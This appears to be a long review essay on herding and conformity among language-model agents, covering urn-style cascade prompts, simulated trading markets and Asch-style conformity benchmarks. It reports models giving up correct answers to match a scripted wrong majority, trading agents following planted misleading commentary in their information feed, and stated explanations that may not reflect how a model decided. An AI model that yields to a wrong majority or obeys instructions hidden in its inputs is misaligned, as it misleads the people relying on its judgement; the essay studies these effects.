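In both models, agents recognise that matching answers may repeat the same information. An observer who overlooks this becomes far too confident. Suppose ten people all follow a visible AI prediction that is right 85 per cent of the time. The odds that they are right are 5.7 to 1, the same as for the AI alone. An observer who mistakes their answers for ten independent judgements, each right 70 per cent of the time, will put the odds at almost 4,800 to 1. Lu and colleagues show that this gap keeps growing as the group gets larger, while the real evidence stays below a fixed limit.

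People can make this mistake too, as in the 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker. Suppose the loan agents report exact probabilities, which would normally let the group learn the truth, but each agent treats every earlier report as if it reflected only private evidence and adds them all up. The second agent then counts the first signal once, the third counts it twice, the fourth four times, and the tenth 256 times. By then, the first signal has as much influence on the tenth agent as the other nine combined. More detailed reports therefore help only if agents can separate what is new in each report from what it repeats.

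Researchers who evaluate AI systems can also mistakenly treat AI judges' votes as independent. Hossain and colleagues tested whether ten AI judges significantly preferred one set of responses over another. On samples of 100 pairs, they found a significant preference 79 per cent of the time when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, compared with 52 per cent when they treated each pair as one observation.

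### Shared evidence and shared reasoning

Agents can share a model without sharing evidence, or the reverse. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song isolated the effect of shared evidence. Song's trading agents saw identical cryptocurrency prices, followed the same risk rules and could not communicate. Each agent also retrieved documents, and Song varied how many were the same for all agents. The average correlation between two agents' trades rose from 0.04 when they shared no documents to 0.41 when they shared all of them. Positions across the whole system became more volatile, and average profits did not systematically improve. Song calls this herding, but it is spurious herding because no agent saw another's trades.

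When agents decide in sequence, an agent that runs on the same model as its predecessors can infer more accurately what evidence they saw, because it can work out how they would have responded to each possibility. This doesn't help if the model makes a systematic mistake. Suppose it wrongly treats irregular freelance income as a sign that a loan applicant will default. Agents that read different bank statements from the same freelancer will all count the irregular income against the applicant. Each unfavourable verdict will seem to confirm the last, and no agent will give the dissenting verdict that might expose the error.

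Asking the same model repeatedly can add little information. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small models. On any one question, a model's answers varied almost independently around its typical answer. But that typical answer was often wrong, so the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent estimates, while thirty from different models were worth 1.65.

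*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) makes a related distinction between errors in programs trained on the same data. Retraining a program may fix an error caused by random choices during training. But if the data contain no examples of some rare group of qualified applicants, every program trained on that data may reject them, and only more data will reliably help.

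*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows that shared reasoning can lead to poor results when agents need to make different choices. In the experiment, 50 agents running on a small GPT-5.4 model repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A road took 60 minutes if half the agents used it and 100 if all of them did. Agents who received no traffic report saw only their own recent travel times, but they still moved almost in unison. Nearly all of them changed roads every day, and the average journey took 96 minutes.

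A daily message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before reduced the average journey to 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would see the same message and might crowd that road. About 96 per cent of the agents now stayed on the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Avoiding the recommended road would have made sense if the others had taken it, but they all reasoned the same way and did not correct the mistake in a hundred rounds.

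The effect was weaker in other models. Agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini also became less likely to take the recommended road, but did not settle on one road. Twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split, whether they saw travel times or the message with the warning. In groups of 20 GPT agents, warning five of them cut the average journey from 71 minutes to 65, while warning all of them raised it to 95. The agents that weren't warned saw the previous day's travel times. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

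### Is sharing one algorithm always worse?

Economists and computer scientists have debated a similar question about firms that use the same algorithm, which they call algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a shared one that is more accurate. They prove that, under some plausible assumptions, there are cases in which each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own. As in a cascade, each firm's best choice leaves the group with less information, because the second firm takes the next name on the shared list instead of adding information from its own algorithm.

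Raghavan later co-wrote a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that the 2021 model assumes independent errors when firms use different algorithms. In practice these algorithms often learn from overlapping data, so switching to them would bring a smaller gain than the model predicts. They also cite a result that if firms can freely choose between shared and independent algorithms, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the market reaches. That bound allows a large loss, but they note that the loss is often much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in its own model of a hiring market.

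Their most important objection is that a shared algorithm can combine many sources of information. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which firms had only rough estimates of each candidate's quality. The average quality of hires was lowest when all the firms relied on a single estimate, higher when each used its own, and highest when all of them used the average of everyone's estimates. The loan agents would likewise benefit from a common file that contained all ten of their findings, but not from replacing those findings with one credit report. Combining information may be expensive, since someone has to collect it all and build a system that can use it.

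Critics also worry that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interviews, compared with less than 1 per cent if the rankings had been random. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whichever algorithms the firms use. This argument does not apply when the number of places is not fixed. If ten banks each lend to everyone they consider creditworthy, a mistake they all share can leave an applicant unable to borrow from any of them.

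Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by the objection that agents who share all their information may stop exploring too soon. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each with an unknown probability of paying off. Everyone picked the option with the better record so far. If the better option started with a run of bad luck, people who all saw the same record could abandon it for good. Separate groups that saw only their own members' results were less likely to all abandon it, so their combined records identified the better option more often.

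## How do language models weigh their own evidence against the choices of others?

The third agent in the loan queue joins the cascade because two approvals outweigh its own unfavourable finding. A language model in its place might give those approvals too much or too little weight. Researchers can measure this by turning Anderson and Holt's urn experiment into a prompt. If the prompt states how reliable each piece of evidence is, they can compare the model's answer with the correct one, given by Bayes' rule.

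### The urn experiment as a prompt

In an early study, *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (2023), Leng and Yuan used a cascade task and concluded from the model's explanations that it followed others because their choices were informative. Zhong and colleagues object in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) that when GPT-4 mentions Bayesian reasoning, it may only be repeating the language of scientific texts in its training data. They instead inferred the influence of each source from the models' answers.

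In one scenario, the model plays a clinician who has to choose between two equally likely diagnoses, appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis. It learns of one symptom, which points to the right diagnosis with a probability of 0.667. It also reads the diagnoses of one to three other clinicians, human or AI, who are each right equally often. The model then reasons step by step, chooses a diagnosis and states its confidence. A legal scenario works the same way with a probability of 0.55, and an investment scenario with 0.70. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, went through 52 cases in each scenario three times.

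The analysis uses log odds because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A clue of precision q adds ln(q/(1 − q)) if it favours one option and subtracts the same amount if it favours the other. Zhong and colleagues converted the models' stated confidence to log odds and used a regression to estimate how far each source had moved it. A source with a weight of 1 had the influence that Bayes' rule prescribes, and a source with a weight of 0.5 had half as much.

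| Scenario | Precision of each source | Weight on own clue | Weight on human advisers | Weight on AI advisers | Followed own clue when the evidence was balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.55 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 40% |
| Medical | 0.667 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 61% |

The models chose the more probable option at least 85 per cent of the time when the evidence favoured it by a single clue, and almost always when the margin was larger. It made no difference whether the advisers were human or AI. In the medical and investment scenarios, the models gave every source too little weight. In the legal scenario, they gave the advisers about one and a half times the correct weight and their own clue slightly too little.

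The effect of these weights on a queue would depend on the precision of the signals. At a precision of 0.70, one earlier approval (0.71) doesn't outweigh an agent's own contrary signal (0.85), but two approvals do (1.42), so a cascade would start at the same point as among perfect reasoners. At 0.55, a single approval (1.55) outweighs the agent's own signal (0.81), so every later agent would copy the first. The queue would then be right 55 per cent of the time instead of about 60. The models' actual choices were less uniform. When their own clue and the advisers' verdicts cancelled out in the legal scenario, they sided with the advisers 60 per cent of the time.

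### Does the extra weight come from social pressure?

Zhong and colleagues interpret the overweighting in the legal scenario as similar to normative influence. On their account, models weigh evidence cautiously when it is fairly reliable but rely on the crowd when it is very uncertain, as people sometimes do. They leave open whether models learned this from human writing or from training that rewards agreeable answers.

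The experiment can't show this, because each level of precision appeared in only one story. The medical and investment scenarios had almost the same precision, yet the weight on the model's own clue was 0.57 in one and 0.85 in the other, so the story probably matters a lot. The models may also have assumed that an experienced legal expert is right more than 55 per cent of the time, despite what the prompt said. If so, following the expert would be informational influence based on a wrong estimate of the expert's accuracy.

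The overweighting is also small in absolute terms. A clue that is right 55 per cent of the time is such weak evidence that a slight misjudgement produces a large weight. A weight of 1.55 means treating an adviser as right 58 per cent of the time. A model that rounded 55 per cent up to 60 would have a weight of about 2.

When two advisers contradict the model's own clue, the correct confidence in the advisers' answer is 55 per cent in the legal scenario, 67 per cent in the medical one and 70 per cent in the investment one. The estimated weights imply that the models would state about 61, 63 and 62 per cent. They may therefore be settling on a figure slightly above 60 per cent with little regard for how reliable the evidence is, which looks like overweighting the advisers when the correct figure is 55 and underweighting them when it is 70. This doesn't fully explain why the models trusted a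 legal adviser more than an equally reliable clue of their own, but the difference is small. They treated the adviser as right 58 per cent of the time and their own clue as right 54 per cent of the time.

A better test would keep the story and the precision fixed and change only the social stakes, as Bito and colleagues did with secret and open ballots. It would also estimate weights for each model separately. The regression let the nine models differ only in a general leaning towards one option, so it can't show that they all weigh evidence alike.

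### Reacting to contrary evidence

Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, found a bias in the opposite direction. Their paper is mainly about a planner that controls how informative agents' private signals are, but they first tested how one model, LG AI Research's EXAONE Deep 32B, updates its beliefs. The model played people deciding whether to buy a car. It received a prior probability that the car was good and a new signal, and reported its revised belief.

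The model reacted too weakly to signals that agreed with the prior and too strongly to signals that contradicted it. It usually acted in line with its reported beliefs, buying the car when it put the probability of a good one above 0.5 and accepting a bet on the car's quality only if the price was below that probability.

An agent with this bias needs a stronger public belief before it enters a cascade. The loan queue's cascade starts after two approvals, at a public belief of 0.845. An agent that treats an unfavourable signal as if it were right 85 per cent of the time would still reject the loan at that point and join the cascade only after a third approval. People have a similar bias.

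The result comes from a single model, and the belief test supplied the prior as a number, whereas agents in a queue have to infer the public belief from what others did. A model might overreact to contrary evidence when it is given the prior and still infer too much from other agents' verdicts, as the models in the legal scenario did.

### How reliable is the other agent?

Zhong and colleagues told the models in their experiment how often the advisers were right, but agents in practice rarely know this about one another. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues withheld this information in a two-urn game with recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic (*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, 2026). The model saw one chip from an urn and read another participant's report of a second chip. The reports were truthful 80 per cent of the time, but the model had to estimate this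 rate itself before combining the two pieces of evidence.

Almost all the models combined the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, given their own estimates of the participant's reliability. The typical error was negligible in nine of ten configurations, which varied the model and how much it reasoned. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 often departed from the rule.

The estimates varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5 never treated a report as worthless in 1,320 sessions, whereas Haiku did so 73 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra usually treated the participant as either no better than a coin flip (33 to 39 per cent of sessions) or perfectly truthful (59 to 66 per cent). If 70 per cent of the chips in an urn have the majority colour, a report that is truthful 80 per cent of the time is as informative as a clue of precision 0.62. Terra would usually treat it as a clue of precision 0.70 or as worthless.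 The wording may have encouraged some of this doubt, since the participant added, "I'm not sure how much that tells us".

Irrelevant descriptions of a participant also changed how much weight the participant's report received. Given the same evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort treated the report as worthless 46 per cent of the time when the prompt described the participant as Black and 9 per cent when it described the participant as white. In the other cases, it trusted the Black participant slightly more, so averaging only those cases would hide the problem.

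Feedback helped Luna estimate the participant's reliability. In a twelve-round version, Luna at low effort was told after each round whether the report had been true, and its average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76. When it was told only that its estimates would be scored, its estimate stayed at 0.5. So a model that handles the arithmetic well may still ignore useful evidence from other agents if it has no record of their reliability.

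### Using what other agents' choices reveal

The participant in the urn game reported evidence directly, but an observer who sees only a choice has to infer what the other agent knew. Kremer and Debo's queue experiment tests this inference with customers who cannot judge a product's quality but can see how long the wait is. If some other customers are well informed, a long wait suggests a good product and a short wait suggests a bad one. If nobody is informed, the wait doesn't indicate quality.

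*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine experiments on business decisions, including this one, with older models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Across the nine experiments, the models largely reproduced the direction of the effects found in people, but often missed the spread and the extremes of human decisions. That variety matters when agents choose in turn, because the group can benefit from members who overrate their own signals.

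Even agents that recognise and copy good choices may gain little as a group. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), ten agents chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs over 100 rounds. In each round, an agent could look at a peer's previous choice and payoff before choosing. Observing, reasoning and choosing all used the same limited allowance of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and an agent that ran out before choosing earned nothing.

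A simple algorithm earned significantly more when it could observe peers than when it worked alone, so the peers' choices contained useful information. The three small language models in the experiment showed no such gain. Access to peers changed total reward by +1.5 per cent for Qwen3-14B, +4.0 per cent for Ministral-3-14B and −20.7 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. Reward per token fell by 30 to 52 per cent, but only the fall for GPT-OSS was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

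In 93 per cent of comparable cases, GPT-OSS agents that copied a peer switched to a better option than any they had found themselves. But they soon stopped trying other options, so the group made fewer discoveries, much as in Banerjee's herd externality. Qwen agents used so many tokens deciding whether and whom to observe that they failed to choose in 19 per cent of rounds, compared with 2 per cent when working alone. Jha and colleagues tried reserving half the tokens for the choice and forcing some independent search, but neither closed the gap.

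In a second experiment, agents using larger models wrote and revised their own instructions for solving tasks. With access to peers, one model learned slightly faster and another spent less, but neither had a clear advantage over independent learners at equal cost. By the end, most agents' instructions descended from one or two of the group's first revisions.

### From a single answer to a cascade

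Most urn-style experiments give one model a history of choices that the researchers wrote. They measure how readily the model would join a cascade, but no cascade can form because no other agent sees its answer.

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why individual answers may not reveal what a group will do. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, then one sees the other's choice and may revise its own. The two always agree if it copies that choice and never agree if it picks the opposite. In both cases, each agent still chooses 1 half the time, so how often it chooses 1 would not alone distinguish a follower from a contrarian.

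Zheng and colleagues also asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, to predict the results of 30 classic social experiments and then to act them out as participants. Each score was the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction. On seven tasks about networks and communication, the models averaged 0.60 for their predictions but only 0.01 for their behaviour. One model's overall behaviour score ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 depending on the wording of the general instructions, which is another reason to be cautious about weights estimated from a single story.

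One of these tasks was a true sequence, in which twelve readers in turn saw a comment and its current score, and could vote it up, vote it down or abstain. In the human study on which the task was based, an initial upvote led to more upvotes later. Among the models, it made no difference in 30 of 40 runs, led to more upvotes in five and led to fewer in five. In one example, the comment proposed longer library hours during exams, and all twelve readers voted it up whether its score started at −1, 0 or +1. This is spurious herding, because there was little to dislike in the proposal and the readers would have agreed without seeing the score.

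Arghal and colleagues also ran their car buyers in sequence, so that each saw the decisions of those before it. In an example with a bad car, perfect reasoners would soon have become almost certain that it was bad. The model's belief that the car was good fell more slowly, because agents overreacted to the occasional favourable message. The resistance to cascades seen in single answers therefore also slowed the group's learning when the group was moving towards the correct conclusion.

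Tests of a single agent can still predict what a group will do if they reproduce what the agent would see in that group. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Measurements of one agent's responses predicted whether posts would spread through networks and how many initial sharers this required. The predictions failed when the measurements recorded only the proportion of followed accounts that had shared the post, and not how many accounts the agent followed. An equivalent test for an agent in the loan queue would measure its response to every combination of earlier verdicts it might see, not just unanimous ones.

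## Do language-model traders follow the market?

A loan agent gains or loses the same amount from a verdict whatever earlier agents decided, but in a market each purchase tends to raise the price for the next buyer. When a trader follows the crowd into an asset, the price may already reflect everything the crowd knew. Copying others is then much less attractive, and in some markets it is never profitable.

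### How a moving price changes the theory

Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, worked out when traders should herd, that is, follow the majority of past trades against their own signal. Suppose an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 100, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Traders arrive one by one and can buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. They deal with a market maker, who sets the price at the asset's expected value given all past trades.

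After two purchases, the public belief that the asset is worth 100 is 0.845, as in the loan queue, so the price is 84.5. The third trader has bad news and values the asset at 70. In the loan queue, a probability of 0.7 was enough for the third agent to approve. Here, buying would mean paying 84.5 for an asset the trader values at 70, so it sells. With good news, it would value the asset at 92.7 and buy. At any price between 0 and 100, a trader values the asset above the price if it has good news and below the price if it has bad news. Every trade therefore reveals the trader's signal, and a cascade can't start.

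This result holds only if the market maker interprets the trades correctly. Avery and Zemsky show that herding can arise if the market maker doesn't know whether there has been any news. Traders who have received a signal know that something has happened, and that earlier trades probably reflect it. The market maker suspects that most trades are random and moves the price slowly, so the price lags behind what informed traders can infer.

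The table compares the two cases for a trader with bad news. In the slow case, news has a 15 per cent chance of occurring, and 95 per cent of traders are informed when it does.

| Purchases minus sales so far | Price with full adjustment | Value on bad news | Price with slow adjustment | Value on bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 49.2 |
| 2 | 84.5 | 70.0 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 92.7 | 84.5 | 61.8 | 83.2 |

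When prices adjust slowly, a lead of two purchases makes it profitable to buy even on bad news. The herd ends once the price has gradually risen enough for private signals to matter again. Avery and Zemsky also found that such herding need not distort prices, because market participants discount trades made during a herd. Prices can become seriously wrong, at least for a while, when participants are also unsure how good the traders' information is.

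### Professionals and language models in the same market

Cipriani and Guarino (2009) tested the theory in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets: An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals*. Their 32 participants worked for financial institutions in London and traded in groups of eight. In every round, participants stated what they would do on good news and on bad news. The computer then picked one of them to trade and adjusted the price. Because the researchers saw both answers, they could tell directly whether a participant was ignoring the news.

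When prices adjusted fully, the professionals seldom herded, but some traded against the market, which the theory doesn't explain. In *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, Cipriani and Guarino had already seen the same pattern among students. When prices adjusted slowly, the professionals herded more, though less than they should have.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The agents received similar instructions, the history of trades, and a record of their own earlier decisions and reasons.

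| Decision | People, full adjustment | AI, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | AI, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on good news, sell on bad | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade on either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Don't trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
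| Sell on good news, buy on bad | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

An agent is in a cascade when it would make the same trade whichever signal it received. Every cascade trade the AI agents made went against the majority of past trades, so none of these trades was herding. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI traders might produce fewer price bubbles than people do.

But the difference in herding itself is small. In a March 2026 revision, Hansen and Lee estimate by simulation that the professionals herded in about 5 per cent of decisions with full adjustment and 6 per cent with slow adjustment. These estimates are rough, and they include some trading against the market in the slow case, although Cipriani and Guarino reported that such trading disappeared there. Most of the gap between 51 and 97 per cent comes from people who declined to trade on one or both signals, which may be caution rather than imitation.

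Buying on good news and selling on bad, which Hansen and Lee call "rational", isn't always the best choice when prices adjust slowly. Herding would have been more profitable in 37 per cent of the AI agents' decisions, but they never herded. The professionals also missed most of their opportunities to profit from herding.

### Valuing the asset at 70 or 30

The agents' explanations suggest why they didn't herd. Many calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone, ignoring earlier trades, and then compared it with the price. A good signal meant a 70 per cent chance that the asset was worth 100, so they valued it at 70. After a bad signal, they valued it at 30.

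In one session with full adjustment, the price had fallen to 15.52, which corresponds to two more sales than purchases. An agent deciding what to do if it received bad news put the value at 30 and chose to buy, against both the market and its own evidence. It expected to gain about 14 lire, the experiment's currency. But the price already reflected the bad news revealed by the earlier sales. A further bad signal lowers the value to 7.3, so the agent should have expected to lose about 8 lire by buying.

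The same shortcut can make agents miss a chance to sell. In another session, when the price was 30, every Claude 3.5 agent declined to trade on bad news because the price matched its estimate. Given the earlier sales, the asset was worth only 15.5, so selling would have earned 14.5 lire on average.

When prices adjust slowly to trades, a trader who considers only its own news can miss the benefit of herding. In an example that Hansen and Lee presented at a conference in June 2026, purchases had outnumbered sales by three, and the price was 61.77. Claude 3.7 had received bad news about the asset, valued it at 30 and chose to sell. A trader who took the earlier trades into account would have valued it at 83 and bought.

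This rule can also explain why the agents followed their signals more often with slow adjustment. With full adjustment, a single purchase takes the price to 70, where an agent using the rule sees no gain from buying on good news. A second purchase takes it to 84.5, where the agent sells on either signal. With slow adjustment, the price leaves the range between 30 and 70 only after a lead of six trades, which is rare in eight rounds. Within that range, an agent using the rule always buys on good news and sells on bad. The rise from 61 to 97 per cent therefore needn't mean that the agents understood the slow market better.

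Claude 3.5 fits this account well. It followed both signals in only 37 per cent of decisions with full adjustment, but in every decision with slow adjustment. Llama 3 did so in 97.7 per cent of decisions with full adjustment and in every decision with slow adjustment. Its explanations rarely contained the calculation, and it seems to have bought on good news and sold on bad with little regard to price.

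Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify all the models' explanations of their decisions. In about 63 per cent, the model valued the asset from the signal alone. Between 10 and 24 per cent, depending on the market, mentioned past trades or trends. The 2026 revision acknowledges that such explanations may not show how a model reached its decision. The answer format also asked for the trade before the explanation. Only Claude 3.7 ran in a mode where the model reasons before answering, and it also ignored the trading history.

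A third version of the experiment fixed the price at 50, which makes it the ordinary cascade model. Herding would have been best in 38 per cent of decisions, but the agents followed their own signals more than 99 per cent of the time. The models that Zhong and colleagues tested with medical and legal cases did take others' choices into account. One likely reason for the difference is that those models were told in the prompt how often each adviser was right, whereas the trading agents had to work out what a purchase revealed.

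### Telling the agents when to herd

A company that used language models for trading would probably try to correct this mistake. To imitate this, Hansen and Lee added a line to the prompt whenever they calculated that herding was optimal, telling the agent to buy, or to sell, regardless of its signal. With slow adjustment, the agents then herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 lire. The rate of herding varied by model, from 75 per cent for Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 to 40 per cent for Claude 3.7 and zero for Nova Pro.

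This shows that most of the models will herd when told to, but not that they can recognise when they should. The models may also have been prompted to herd too often. For three of the four models, Hansen and Lee count herding as optimal in every round after the first, although by their own formulas a single earlier trade is never enough to make herding optimal.

Other changes to the prompt had less effect. The agents behaved much the same whether each lira was worth nothing or a million pounds. Asking them to act like a typical human, driven partly by greed and fear, didn't make them herd either.

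Changing the colours of the signals mattered more. The original experiment used white for good news and blue for bad. Results were similar when green meant good and red meant bad, but swapping those two colours made agents sell on good news and buy on bad in about a quarter of all decisions. Nearly all these errors came from Claude 3.5, which got every decision backwards. Llama 3 sometimes bought whatever the signal, and in one case bought at 99 on bad news because the price was rising and others had bought. Claude 3.7 was largely unaffected, so this weakness may fade as models improve. But if many traders rely on a model that has it, they could all misread the same unusual news at once.

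### What would happen to prices?

An agent that ignores past trades loses money but keeps revealing its own evidence, which can help the market. In the 2026 revision, Hansen and Lee simulated markets of 100 rounds in which traders made each kind of decision as often as the AI agents had. With full adjustment, the price moved quickly towards the asset's true value, even when half the traders behaved like the professionals. Agents that had been told when to herd usually brought the slow-moving price to the true value faster, but in a few of their runs the price settled on the wrong value. After 100 rounds, the error was at most 0.13 in three quarters of runs and 99.99 in the worst.

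The simulation assumes that traders make the same mix of decisions at every price. But agents that value the asset at 70 on good news would all start selling once the price rose above 70. If the asset were really worth 100 and only these agents were trading, their sales would keep pushing the price back down. Hansen and Lee found little change in behaviour when they extended the experiment from 8 rounds to 20, but that is still far short of 100 rounds. Each model also took part in only four sessions per market, with the same asset values and signals for every model, so the percentages come from few independent price histories.

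The experiment gives each agent an independent private signal and lets it know exactly how reliable that signal is. Real traders can't count on either condition. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI traders who rely on private information might react to news in more varied ways. They add in the revision that reactions could become less varied if traders use AI to interpret the news, because their signals would be more alike.

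### Similar trades without herding

Similar models or shared documents can also produce spurious herding, as they did among Song's trading agents. Collusion differs from both genuine and spurious herding because the traders coordinate to earn more than they would under competition. Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading algorithms learned to collude.

Hansen and Lee's revision still uses the same four models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Experiments with newer models have mostly studied how similar the models' responses are, not whether agents give up private evidence to follow others. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) had seven models respond separately to 64 trading scenarios, then removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remainder was more strongly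 correlated between more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. The models may have shared errors, or they may have reacted sensibly to the same price trends or analysts' opinions. The evidence for a link with capability is also weaker than 21 pairs of models would suggest, because the pairs came from only seven models.

Similar behaviour among agents made prices more accurate when their information was correct. In simulated markets with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 Flash model, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then gave all the agents commentary claiming that the fair value shown to them was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only AI agents trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Only 42 per cent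 of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100 per cent under neutral commentary. The misleading commentary also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily they obey instructions in their information feed.

Using several models doesn't guarantee varied trading, because agents running on one of them can place most of the orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, put five agents from each of three model families into a simulated market. When an announcement of layoffs included an explanation, the agents running on Mistral's model traded at 75 per cent of their opportunities, up from 14 per cent. Their share of all orders in that round rose from 17.5 to 57.4 per cent.

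Traders can also follow past prices without following other traders' information. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) adapted a classic experiment on price bubbles and found that AI agents expected recent price movements to continue. Most of Hansen and Lee's agents, by contrast, ignored the history, perhaps because each received a signal of known reliability from which it could calculate a value. An agent without such information may rely more on the trend. Hansen and Lee also cite a 2025 experiment by Henning and colleagues in which AI agents kept prices close to true value. Those agents knew the expected dividends and interest rates, so they could calculate what the asset was worth.

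*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) examines agents that traded cryptocurrency tokens with real money. It describes "attention cascades" like those in ordinary speculative markets, even though the agents followed different users' instructions. All the agents ran on one Qwen model, and the paper suggests that the common model, similar prompts and shared view of the market probably amplified the cascades. Yet 92.9 per cent of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. This rules out complete uniformity but not herding, since a period with fifty buyers and one seller would also count.

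## How often does a wrong majority change a language model's answer?

Trading records rarely show whether agents influenced one another or reacted to the same news. Experimenters can remove this doubt by writing the other agents' answers themselves. Asch controlled the other answers in his experiments with people by using accomplices. Each group spent 18 rounds judging which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. In 12 of the rounds, the accomplices all named the same, clearly wrong line before the one real participant answered.

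Participants went along with the accomplices in about a third of these critical rounds, although people working alone almost never get the task wrong. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that three accomplices were enough for the full effect, with an error rate of 33.3 per cent. Participants differed widely, and about 30 per cent gave wrong answers in at least half of the critical rounds.

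### From lines to questions

Most versions of Asch's experiment for language models replace the lines with a question that has one right answer. The model first answers alone, then answers the same question again after seeing wrong answers that the researchers wrote and attributed to several peers. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), an early study of this kind, turned the experiment into a question-and-answer dialogue. The paper notes that critics faulted Asch for not controlling eye contact and other cues. A written prompt avoids this problem because it doesn't contain those cues.

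The conformity rate is based only on the questions a model answers correctly alone. It is the share of those questions on which the model then switches to the majority's wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right alone, and later gives the majority's wrong answer to 30. Alone, it had already given that same wrong answer to 20 of the 30 and had answered the other 10 correctly. The conformity rate is therefore 10 out of 60, or 17 per cent. Counting all 30 would treat the 20 shared mistakes as influence, confusing spurious herding with real herding.

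Even when a study counts only the questions a model answers correctly on its own, some of those answers may be lucky guesses. A model that knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest from four options will get about 55 right, including 15 by luck. If it switches to the majority's wrong answer on one of those 15, it is giving up a guess rather than something it knew. Harder tests contain more of these lucky guesses.

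### BenchForm, the first broad benchmark

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (January 2025), Weng, Chen and Wang introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions on logic and language. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are for models several generations behind today's.

Each model answered alone and then in four situations with six scripted peers. In the two single-round situations, the peers either all gave the right answer or all gave the same wrong answer. The other two had several rounds of questions before the final one. In the "trust" version, the peers answered the earlier questions correctly and the final one wrongly. In the "doubt" version, they did the reverse.

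Weng and colleagues found that a single round of wrong answers from peers made the largest models of five series abandon 23.5 per cent of their correct answers on average. The figure was 31.3 per cent in the trust version and 47.2 per cent in the doubt version. The doubt figure doesn't measure conformity to a wrong majority, because the peers in that version end up giving the right answer. It counts any change from right to wrong, so it reflects excessive distrust, or perhaps confusion caused by the peers' earlier wrong answers.

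The rate also varied greatly between models. In the single wrong round, it was 10.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B and 39.7 per cent for Gemma 2 27B. The small Qwen2-7B abandoned 95.3 per cent of its correct answers, but it also accepted its peers' correction on 98.7 per cent of the questions it had got wrong. It copied its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, so its conformity rate is little evidence of how it treats errors in particular.

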